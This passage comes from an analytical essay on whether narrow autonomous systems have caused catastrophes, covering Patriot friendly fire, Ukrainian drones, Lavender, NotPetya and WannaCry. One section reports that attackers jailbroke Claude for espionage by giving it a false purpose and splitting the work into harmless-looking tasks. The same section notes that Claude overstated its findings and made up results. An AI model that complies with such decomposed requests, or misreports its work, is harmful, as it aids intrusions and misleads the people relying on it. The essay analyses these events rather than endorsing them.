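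Other safeguards failed too. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without showing the crew any warning. The battery could have checked for a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded those codes, probably because the battery had no data link to its battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

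The rules of engagement nevertheless allowed the crew to fire in self-defense. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognize false alarms. The RAF board said they had about a minute to decide and thought the computer might have reclassified the jet if they had waited. Hawley puts the time at less than 10 seconds, which would have left little time to wait.

In McCarthy's account, the crew seem to have decided to fire. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also describes them as acting on the computer's recommendation. If so, human approval was in place but made no difference, because the crew had almost no independent information to check the computer against. The board found no fault with them.

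### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any more missiles were fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode because semi-automatic mode was too slow against ballistic missiles, but, as Hawley explains, they put the launchers on standby. The computer could still decide to fire, but no missile would launch until someone made a launcher ready.

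The safeguard failed eleven days after the first loss. Radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the air battle at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare to fire, and either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it in the rush. Because they were in that mode, the first available launcher fired once the launchers were ready.

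The battery fired a PAC-3 interceptor at a ballistic missile that did not exist. The PAC-3 was a new type that steers itself into its target with its own seeker at the end of its flight. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be nearby, and the missile destroyed the jet and killed the pilot. According to most summaries, including Hawley's own from 2007, the system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. His later account, followed here, is worse in one respect, because it means the battery fired when there was no real object at its target.

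Brookings gives a different account, from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which the Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The two accounts conflict on whether anyone knowingly approved the shot, but in both, a person could have held fire and didn't exercise any real judgment about the target.

The standby order shows how a safeguard added in a hurry can fail. The order turned a routine preparation into the final permission to fire, and the tactical director apparently didn't realize this. An Army board recommended reprimanding him because he had not stopped the interception after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

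In a third mistake, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot believed was an enemy missile site. Nobody died. The error was human, and it occurred in the same confused airspace.

### Two errors in millions of chances, or two in eleven shots

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, tried to estimate how rare these errors were. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, and about 60 Patriot fire units were in the region. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been 41,000 × 60, or about 2.5 million, chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Two wrongful shots would mean one error in about 1.2 million chances.

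The real rate is uncertain because no unit could see every flight. If three units saw the average flight, there were only 123,000 chances for an error, and the error rate was about one in 60,000. But a computer may classify the same aircraft many times during one flight, which would mean more chances. The board referred only to "millions" of possible observations, and sensibly concluded that even a very unlikely failure will probably happen given that many opportunities.

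Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The Patriots engaged all nine, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths, and the board judged the missile defense a "substantial success".

American units fired in 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two that destroyed friendly aircraft, so Hawley puts the share of wrongful engagements at 2/11, or 18%. This is the chance that the target was friendly once a battery had fired. The one-in-a-million figure comes from the same events, but the board's numbers concern the chance that a battery would fire at a friendly aircraft it detected.

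The share of wrongful shots depends on the number of real missiles as well as the system's error rate. Suppose there were 2.5 million observations of friendly aircraft, and the Patriots always fired at real missiles. With only nine real missiles, the error rate would have had to fall to about one in 27 million to reduce wrongful shots from 18% of the total to 1%. But if Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, only about 0.2% of the shots would have been wrong. People would probably have called the system extremely reliable, even though it would have been no better.

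The board noted that crews used a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks, in a war where nearly everything in the air was friendly. A safety record from one mix of targets may therefore be weak evidence about safety with another. The record also covers only eleven engagements. If we treat them as independent trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for the long-run share of wrongful shots runs from about 2% to 52%.

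### What kept the deaths at three

Three deaths is far below the catastrophe threshold of 100. At the same rate, the batteries would have killed about 36 people in a year of such fighting, still below the threshold.

A shortage of missiles doesn't explain why the Patriots shot down so few friendly aircraft. There were dozens of fire units, and each launcher could hold four of the older interceptors or up to 16 PAC-3s, so they had enough missiles to shoot down many more.

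Changes of procedure did more, though the first one failed. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controls Army Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing, even in self-defense, without its specific approval for each shot. The Patriots launched nothing more during the invasion. But Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. Requiring human approval prevented further losses, but only by nearly disabling the system, and only after two aircraft had been destroyed.

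Under a later and more permanent rule in the Army's manual, according to Brookings, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. They may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically use automatic mode. This rule would not have protected either of the jets lost in 2003, because the computer classified the first as an anti-radiation missile and the second as a ballistic missile.

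The Army made other improvements, adding oversight to the chain of decisions and teaching crews to question the computer. Even so, Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents were "still all-too-frequent" in a later test of upgraded software. Part of the problem, Hawley concluded, is that people are very poor at watching a machine for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. The general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley writes that when the crew is badly trained, such a system is in practice fully automatic, whichever mode is selected.

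The Patriot's narrow task ruled out many kinds of harm, since the system can only hit things that fly within its range. But in 2003 its official task was narrower than its abilities. The Defense Science Board notes that the Patriots were there to stop ballistic missiles and to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, and had no assigned role against aircraft. Keeping to this task depended on the computer's ability to tell a missile from a jet, so the limit failed whenever the computer mistook a jet for a missile. Knight's router was different because it could only trade.

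The Patriot's modest capability explains its errors better than it explains the low death toll. A computer that was better at classifying objects could have prevented both losses, which is a point in favor of more capable narrow systems. But the interceptor's own seeker, one of the Patriot's improvements, made the second loss possible. Without it, the interceptor might have flown toward the false track and hit nothing.

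The death toll probably stayed low mainly because of which aircraft were in the air. Each wrongful shot destroyed a jet with one or two people aboard, and airliners mostly avoid the skies over an invasion. On July 3, 1988, by contrast, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf, and killed all 290 people aboard, nearly three times the threshold.

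The *Vincennes* had Aegis, an automated system that tracks aircraft and controls a ship's weapons, but the captain decided to fire the missiles. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward them. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and sending a civilian code. Under stress, the crew misread or misreported the data.

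Flight 655 therefore doesn't count as a catastrophe caused by an autonomous system, so it doesn't refute premise 2 of the argument from the record. It does weaken the case that requiring human approval would solve the problem behind the Patriot losses. The crew in 1988 misread correct data from the computer, while the Patriot crews in 2003 trusted a computer that was wrong. The 1988 disaster was widely known among specialists, yet Hawley found no mention of it in the Patriot documents he reviewed.

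### The aircraft lost over Kuwait in 2026

Counting such cases requires knowing who or what fired, and early reports can get this wrong. On March 2, 2026, in the first days of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E jets went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks. Because Kuwait has Patriot batteries, readers could easily have assumed that Patriots had shot down friendly aircraft again, as in 2003.

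A day later, people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet instead of a missile battery on the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members pointed to heat-seeking missiles with small warheads, fired from behind. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

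Later reports didn't settle the matter, and no final finding was made public. CBS News reported that one of the airmen had survived a second shootdown, over Iran. According to Middle East Eye's summary of that report, both Kuwaiti air defenses and a Kuwaiti fighter were involved in the first incident, while Ynetnews wrote that Kuwait's air force had shot down all three jets. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, noted in late September that the public still had no full explanation of how the misidentification happened. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, lists the losses as friendly fire without naming a shooter and says its count could change as attributions change.

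Someone keeping a list of air-defense accidents could have added three aircraft on March 2, more than the Patriots destroyed in 2003, but would have had good reason to remove them the next day. Calling the cause pilot error would also be premature, because the reports don't establish what the F/A-18's radar and identification equipment showed the pilot.

The Kuwait incident also fits a run of friendly-fire cases in which people apparently made the decision. In December 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land on its carrier. On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment blamed another US aircraft. People make this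 mistake without an automatic mode. Finding out whether it happens more often with the Patriot would also require counting the friendly aircraft that came within range of human-controlled weapons, and the public accounts of these incidents don't give that number.

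## Attack drones and targeting software since 2022

A Patriot crew can stop a launch if someone notices the mistake in time, but some attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry no radio link, so nobody can call them back after takeoff. In Gaza, Israeli officers approved each strike but reportedly relied on software to identify targets. Both kinds of system are narrow, and both have operated in wars with many civilian deaths, so it matters a great deal how many of those deaths one attributes to the software.

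### Which step is automatic

A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. Jamming can cut the pilot's connection to the drone before it reaches its target, so developers on both sides have automated parts of the pilot's job with onboard software.

| Step | What the software does | What a person still decides | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Holds a course without satellite positioning, for instance by comparing the ground with stored images | The route and the target | Drones and missiles under jamming |
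| Lock-on | Follows a target until impact | The target | Large scale |
| Choice of target | Recognizes a type of object and attacks an example of it | The area and the types of object | Tests and some attacks |

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation published in August, reports that until recently machine vision was used on a large scale only for lock-on in the last part of an attack, after an operator had picked the target. The Ukrainian news agency УНН, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), likewise reported in September that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

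In practice, lock-on and choice of target can be hard to tell apart. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes a user in Ukraine's forces who is delighted that the AI finds a target from a kilometer away and marks it with a square, even when the user can't see it. A pilot who accepts the square without seeing the target approves the strike without checking much. The Bumblebee, a drone made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, automates more of the attack. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), its AI picks out a particular target, locks on and completes the attack, with or without a pilot.

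Claims about the effect of these drones are hard to use for the same reason. Dubovyk (2026), in *CIA Director*, reports that CIA head John Ratcliffe credited Ukrainian AI-guided drones with cutting the average Russian recruit's survival time on the battlefield to 20 to 30 minutes. The figure comes from an official's statement, not a published measurement, and "AI-guided" could refer to any row of the table.

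### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. A cheap Molniya drone exploded near a gas station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

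Ukrainian investigators think that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where its software was to find a final target by itself. The Molniyas that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for linking to an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers sold for robotics and machine vision. The data on one module weren't encrypted, so investigators could see stored images of the terrain and code for recognizing certain kinds of objects. The Insider reports that the software had been trained to recognize propane tanks.

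The missing antennas show that nobody could steer or stop the drone, but they don't show that its software selected targets, because a missile that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The recognition code is much better evidence of that, but the public learned of it from officials of a country at war with the drone's owner. Those officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the Times article. The account is probably right, but outsiders can't check its most important claim, that the software selected targets.

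The drone reportedly failed to steer around a building near the gas station and blew up before it reached the tanks. Unlike the Patriot losses, in which the operators never wanted to hit a friendly jet, this was a deliberate attack, since someone on the Russian side sent the drone to a civilian gas station. It might have killed more people if it had worked as intended.

It is unclear how common such attacks are. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the deadly strike, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported use on a larger scale than testing. Ukraine's former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing their own target-selecting systems in Crimea, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks. In November, activists still described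 independent strikes as limited to select instances, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Passing the catastrophe threshold would take 34 strikes as deadly as this one within twelve months, if deaths in war count toward it.

### What limits one drone, and what limits hundreds

A small battery-powered drone like the Molniya carries a few kilograms of explosives and can fly tens of kilometers before its battery runs out and it comes down. It can attack only once, and someone has to build and launch a replacement. These physical limits apply even if the software is badly wrong, which makes them more dependable than supervision by a tired operator.

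Launching many drones together increases the total explosive payload but not the range or battery life. If each drone needs its own pilot, an army can fly only as many at once as it has trained pilots and usable radio channels. The drones no longer need pilots, so the limit becomes the supply of drones and launch crews. Russia reportedly sent the Molniyas in successive large waves.

Supply is a weak limit too. The Nvidia module costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia denies selling it in Russia but told the Times that resellers offer it widely and that the company can't track each device. Ukrainian military intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after the West had restricted such exports to Russia. It isn't established whether the missile chooses its own targets. A small warhead limits the Molniya, but an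 army could put the same recognition software on something much larger.

A hundred drones running the same software can also all make the same mistake, whereas a hundred pilots would make different ones. If the software mistook a certain type of bus for a fuel truck, one drone would hit one bus, but a few hundred drones over a city might hit every such bus they came across. Errors of this kind are likely in war. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, warns that battlefields will always be more varied than the data used to build and test autonomous systems.

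Staff at Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop the faulty router. Nobody can call off a drone that has no receiver, so human control is limited to decisions made before launch. The lack of a link protects the drone from jamming, but it may also leave victims less protected, since Zakharchenko reports that conventional drone detectors may give no early warning of the new Molniyas.

Drones could in principle be more careful than people. Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 study of the Patriot losses that Brookings cites, argues that a machine doesn't need to fire in self-defense. It can wait and move closer to confirm the target, even at the risk of being destroyed. That makes sense for a drone that can return home, but a drone that destroys itself in the attack can't wait long when its battery is draining and it can't check the target with an operator.

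### Lavender

Target-nomination software proposes people or places to attack, and officers decide whether to accept each proposal. The most detailed public account of such software is *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It describes Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had firsthand experience with AI-generated targets.

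According to Abraham, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belonged to the armed wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members to identify people with similar characteristics. Officers chose a cutoff, and people who scored above it became potential targets. The list held about 37,000 names at its peak, but the number changed often because it depended on the cutoff.

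About two weeks into the war, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% had ties to Hamas. It then let officers use the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in these roles. Another program alerted officers when a listed man entered his family home, and the air force often bombed him there.

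Reviewing all 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of work, at 20 seconds each, and 37,000 hours at an hour each. The system's appeal was its speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a related system, which proposes buildings and other sites, had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, when the army had previously found about 50 a year.

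A 10% error rate on 37,000 names means about 3,700 people wrongly listed. If the sample had 300 names, sampling error would put the figure between about 2,600 and 5,100. The definition of an error is a bigger problem. One of Abraham's sources said the training data treated some civil defense workers as Hamas operatives, and a check that used the same loose definition would have counted them as correctly listed. Accuracy probably also fell whenever officers lowered the cutoff to get more names.

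The army denied the central claim, telling the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful. The two accounts of this review could both be true, since an army can require an independent examination and officers under pressure can do it in 20 seconds. But the accounts conflict on whether the software predicted who was a militant. Abraham's sources are anonymous and nobody outside the army can inspect the system, so outsiders can't check either side's account of the error rate.

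### Software, permissions or pace

One view is that the software caused the deaths, because it put the wrong people on the list. If Abraham's figures are right, it wrongly listed 3,700 people, and strikes on one in 37 of them would have killed 100, enough to pass the threshold. Premise 2 of the argument from the record, that no narrow autonomous system has caused a catastrophe, would then be false.

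Commanders' permissions are another possible cause. Abraham's sources said that, early in the war, the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The New York Times reported in December 2024, from its own investigation, that an order on October 7 had let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. If the air force bombed 100 homes with permission to kill up to 15 civilians in each, and 10 of the strikes were aimed at wrongly listed people, a perfect list would prevent those 10 strikes and save up to 160 people, including the 10 targets. The other 90 strikes could still kill up to 1,350 civilians without any software error. These are upper limits, since many strikes killed fewer people than the rules allowed, but the permissions still look far more deadly than the errors.

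On this view, Gaza does not count as a narrow-AI catastrophe, because people decided how many deaths to accept. Bombing without AI has killed huge numbers of civilians in many wars. But the army needed the names of targets before it could use those permissions. Before the war, according to Abraham, it approved such strikes on people's homes only for senior figures, and only after a long individual check. At that pace, the army could not have extended the strikes to tens of thousands of junior members without software.

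The remaining factor is the pace of approval. Officers knew that about one name in ten was wrong but had no time to find out which. If approval took 20 seconds and rarely changed the outcome, Lavender and its reviewers worked much like an autonomous system, even though a person approved each strike. Hawley thought the same of Patriot missile systems with badly trained crews. Gaza would then count as a narrow-AI catastrophe caused by the loss of effective human review.

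The permissions probably explain most of the civilian deaths, and the pace best explains why known errors went uncorrected. So the case shouldn't count as a plain failure of AI, but it can't support the claim that narrow AI has a clean record either. Lavender's narrowness did very little to protect anyone, because it only scored people and the harm depended on what the army did with the scores. A more accurate version would have listed fewer innocent people, but commanders might also have trusted it with more strikes and looser rules.

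### Speculation about the 2026 Iran war

In the 2026 war with Iran, there has been more suspicion that AI was at fault than evidence that it was. Three days after the loss of the three F-15s over Kuwait, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the incident to the danger of automated weapons. A recent clash between US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the AI company Anthropic, over weapons that could make fatal decisions without human input, encouraged this link. The magazine said a Kuwaiti Patriot was generally suspected of shooting the planes down, but conceded that the public may never learn whether software, people or both were at fault.

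No public finding attributes the loss of the jets to software. Even if one did, it would concern how aircraft are identified and would not be evidence about programs that propose targets on the ground. Before counting such a program as the cause of deaths in Iran, we would need to know at least what it proposed and how someone checked the proposal. Abraham's sources gave that kind of detail about Gaza, but the Kuwait incident provides none of it.

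When an attack drone explodes in Ukraine, it destroys much of its own hardware, so investigators learn most from the better-preserved computers of drones that failed to explode. They can't easily tell whether a drone that did explode hit the target its software had selected. Neither army publishes how many autonomous drones it has launched, so the three known deaths could mean that errors are rare, that launches are rare, or that few errors become known.

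### More weapons before there are rules

Militaries are likely to use more autonomous systems in war soon. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). In the United States, Hegseth announced on September 30 that he wanted an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programs. Vincent obtained an internal memo of November 30 that sets a goal for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

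Congress must authorize a new command of this kind, though according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass a law. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Many of these may still have remote pilots, but removing the pilot would mostly take a change of software. The plan means there will be many more weapons that could be converted this way, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon will soon let machines choose targets on a large scale.

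On November 21, 2026, a UN conference in Geneva decided to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. Seven countries, not led by any major military power, had proposed formal negotiations on a rulebook to prevent or limit killing without human control. The proposal failed because the conference works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. According to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), opposition from arms producers including the US, Russia and Israel weakened the agreement and left open whether any rules will be binding.

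The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that governments were content to keep talking for a fourteenth year while the weapons were already in use. If both timetables hold, the American command will start work some months before the UN's experts have to finish their text.

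## NotPetya, WannaCry and the rise of AI-run cyberattacks

Unlike Lavender, which only proposed targets for an air force to bomb, a computer worm does its damage itself as it spreads. In 2017, two worms, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June, hit companies and public services around the world. Both were narrow, since they could only spread and then lock or wipe computers, and autonomous, since nobody approved each infection. They are therefore the most direct test so far of premise 2 of the argument from the record, that no narrow autonomous system has caused a catastrophe.

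### What NotPetya cost

NotPetya first struck computers in Ukraine and then spread through company networks to other continents. The victims included the advertising group WPP, the food company Mondelez, the drugmaker Merck and the delivery company FedEx (CNN, 2018). The shipping company Maersk, which had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, lost $300 million, and ports closed worldwide, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Axios also cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine.

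*NotPetya Malware Attack* (Shields, 2024), a student paper, lists losses for four companies: $870 million for Merck, $400 million for FedEx's European subsidiary, $250 million to $300 million for Maersk and $188 million for Mondelez. Together these come to about $1.7 billion. In February 2018 the White House spoke of "billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia, and the Americas". The best-known estimate is $10 billion, which Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) takes from Andy Greenberg's reporting for WIRED. An early 2018 estimate of more than $1.2 billion in costs to companies looks too low, given the losses of these four.

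Even the lowest figure exceeds the $1 billion catastrophe threshold, but that threshold is for property damage, and these losses include missed sales and late shipments. Maersk replaced tens of thousands of machines, according to Fortune (2018). If it bought 50,000 at $1,000 each, the hardware would account for only $50 million of its loss. Wiped data might also count as property damage, though a court would have to decide that.

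The threshold also covers significant disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum loss, which is easier to show. The Japan Times (2018) describes a virus that "crippled parts of Ukraine's infrastructure", and the closed ports are further evidence. NotPetya meets the threshold on any reasonable reading, so premise 2 is false as stated.

Anyone who counts decades of quiet operation as evidence of safety has to count NotPetya as well. A defender of the premise could reply that NotPetya wasn't AI, which is fair as far as Tsalidis's two model bills go, since its makers wrote its rules by hand and both bills exclude software of that kind. But most of those quiet decades also came from hand-written rules, like those in Knight's order router.

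### How WannaCry stopped

WannaCry began to spread on May 12, 2017, locking files and demanding a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The attackers had not specifically targeted the National Health Service (NHS), but five emergency departments couldn't treat some of their patients. The NHS recorded 6,912 canceled appointments and operations, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO* gives an estimate of about 19,000 for the true number. In October 2018 the British health department estimated the cost to the NHS at about £92 million, which is far below the threshold, though the NHS was only one of many victims.

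Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped the outbreak that evening without quite meaning to. He noticed that WannaCry's code contained the address of a website that didn't exist, and he registered the address to track the spread of infections, which TechCentral reports cost him £8.50. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, written under his pen name, MalwareTech (2017), he explains that this was routine work and that he had registered several thousand such addresses in the past year. Each copy of WannaCry tried to contact the website before doing any damage and shut down if it got an answer, so once Hutchins owned the address, new copies that could reach it did no harm.

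HotHardware's *Security Researcher Temporarily Stops WannaCry Global Ransomware Attack Dead In Its Tracks* supposes that WannaCry's author included the check as an off switch. Whatever its purpose, a more careful author could have left it out. Three days later, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced that the firm had stopped a new version, which used a different address but kept the same flaw, by registering that address.

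Microsoft also helped by issuing patches even for versions of Windows it no longer supported. NHS staff worked through the weekend to prevent a new wave of infections on Monday. The timing was lucky too, because the attack came on a Friday and family doctors' offices usually close on weekends.

The check was part of WannaCry's own code, but it did nothing to slow the spread until Hutchins, an outsider, registered the address. In practice, the spread was limited by a person who happened to find a very cheap way to intervene.

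### How NotPetya ran out, and how Maersk recovered

Nobody found a kill switch for NotPetya like the one in WannaCry. It seems to have stopped spreading mainly because the remaining machines had the right patches, ran other operating systems or were off the network. By then it had done much of its damage.

Maersk's recovery from NotPetya depended on a server that a blackout had knocked offline before the attack. The company kept a directory of who could use which of its systems, with copies on about 150 servers. These servers constantly updated one another, so in theory any of them could replace the rest (Bekker, 2018). The plan didn't allow for an attack that could wipe them all at once. After calling hundreds of administrators around the world, Maersk's staff found one intact copy on the offline server, in Ghana. The office's connection was so slow that sending the data to England would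 have taken days.

Maersk's former security chief instead places the surviving server in Lagos, Nigeria, where the power had been out for 48 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). In both accounts, a single copy survived because of an accidental power cut. Maersk had backups of other data, but the index to them was on an infected server. The surviving copy helped with the repairs but did nothing to slow NotPetya.

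The code itself also limited both programs. Both attacked Windows machines, and Maersk's Linux systems and mainframes escaped infection. WannaCry spread within networks and also searched the wider internet, but NotPetya moved mainly within networks it had already entered, which probably helps explain why so much of its damage was in Ukraine. Neither program could adapt when defenders responded, and copies of WannaCry kept checking the same address after Hutchins had bought it.

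That rigidity reflects limited capability rather than a narrow range of tasks. A worm that could detect that its copies were shutting down and remove the check would still perform only one task. Narrowness did limit both programs to spreading and damaging data, but this gave little protection because almost every large organization now depends on its data.

### Does it matter that NotPetya was a weapon?

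The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and Russia denied it. The British defense secretary, Gavin Williamson, said the world had "entered a new era of warfare". One might argue that if NotPetya was a weapon, the people who built and released it are responsible for its harm. On this view, NotPetya doesn't belong in a record of accidents, just as a bomb that explodes on its target isn't evidence of how often safe products fail.

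The argument is right about blame but less convincing about the record, because a good part of the harm looks like an accident. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", and Boing Boing describes a cyberweapon that escaped. It isn't clear that anyone in Moscow chose Merck or Maersk as targets, although the attackers may not have minded hitting them. If four-fifths of a $10 billion loss was in Ukraine, the rest of the world lost $2 billion. ESET's percentage may count infected computers instead of money, but the four companies' $1.7 billion in losses supports much the same conclusion. So the harm that the attackers may not have intended exceeded $1 billion on its own, subject to the same doubt about what counts as property.

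It is also unclear who counts as the maker of either worm. Both relied on a hacking tool developed by the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and leaked it online in April 2017, and other people then built it into WannaCry and NotPetya. If the tool's developer had been a private company with a safe harbor for narrow systems, Merck would have had to prove that the company was careless, perhaps in guarding the tool. Under strict liability, it might not have had to. Stolen and misused tools are therefore among the cases that a safe harbor would affect most, and leaving them out of the record would understate the safe harbor's drawbacks.

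One could rewrite premise 2 to say that no narrow autonomous system has caused a catastrophe by accident when used by people who meant no harm. The 2017 attacks don't contradict that version, but it is much less useful to a legislature, which can't assume that only well-meaning people will get hold of a system.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Worms can attack many victims with little extra effort, but they attack them all the same way. Skilled human intruders can adapt to each victim, but there are few of them and their work takes time. AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, can to some extent both attack many victims and adapt to each one.

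According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude model against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of break-ins. The attackers gave Claude a false purpose for the work and split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests per second.

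People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked on a stolen database for two to six hours, and the review took five to 20 minutes. Both reviews were longer than the 20 seconds that one officer said he gave each of Lavender's targets, but the reviewers were trying to make the attack succeed, so their approval didn't protect anyone.

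Claude's mistakes gave the targets some protection. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, claiming that passwords worked when they didn't or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Of the limits in this case, Claude's unreliability is the one most clearly due to modest capability, and better models could remove it.

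Anthropic ended the campaign by banning the attackers' accounts over about ten days and warning the organizations affected. It could ban them because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. An attacker who downloads an open model and runs it privately has no account to ban. Anthropic is the only source for most of these details, and it promotes Claude for cyber defense, though a company has little reason to invent a story in which its own product helped spies.

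### The rise since September 2026

For much of 2026, officials expected a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks but had not yet observed one. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On November 3, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts had still not seen attackers exploit flaws as fast as new ones were being discovered.

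Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may not refer to exactly the same thing. Still, anyone who argued in October that the predicted wave of attacks had not arrived would have been relying on an apparent lull that was partly due to delayed reporting.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said none of the weaknesses exploited were novel and good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Their tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be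 stealthier.

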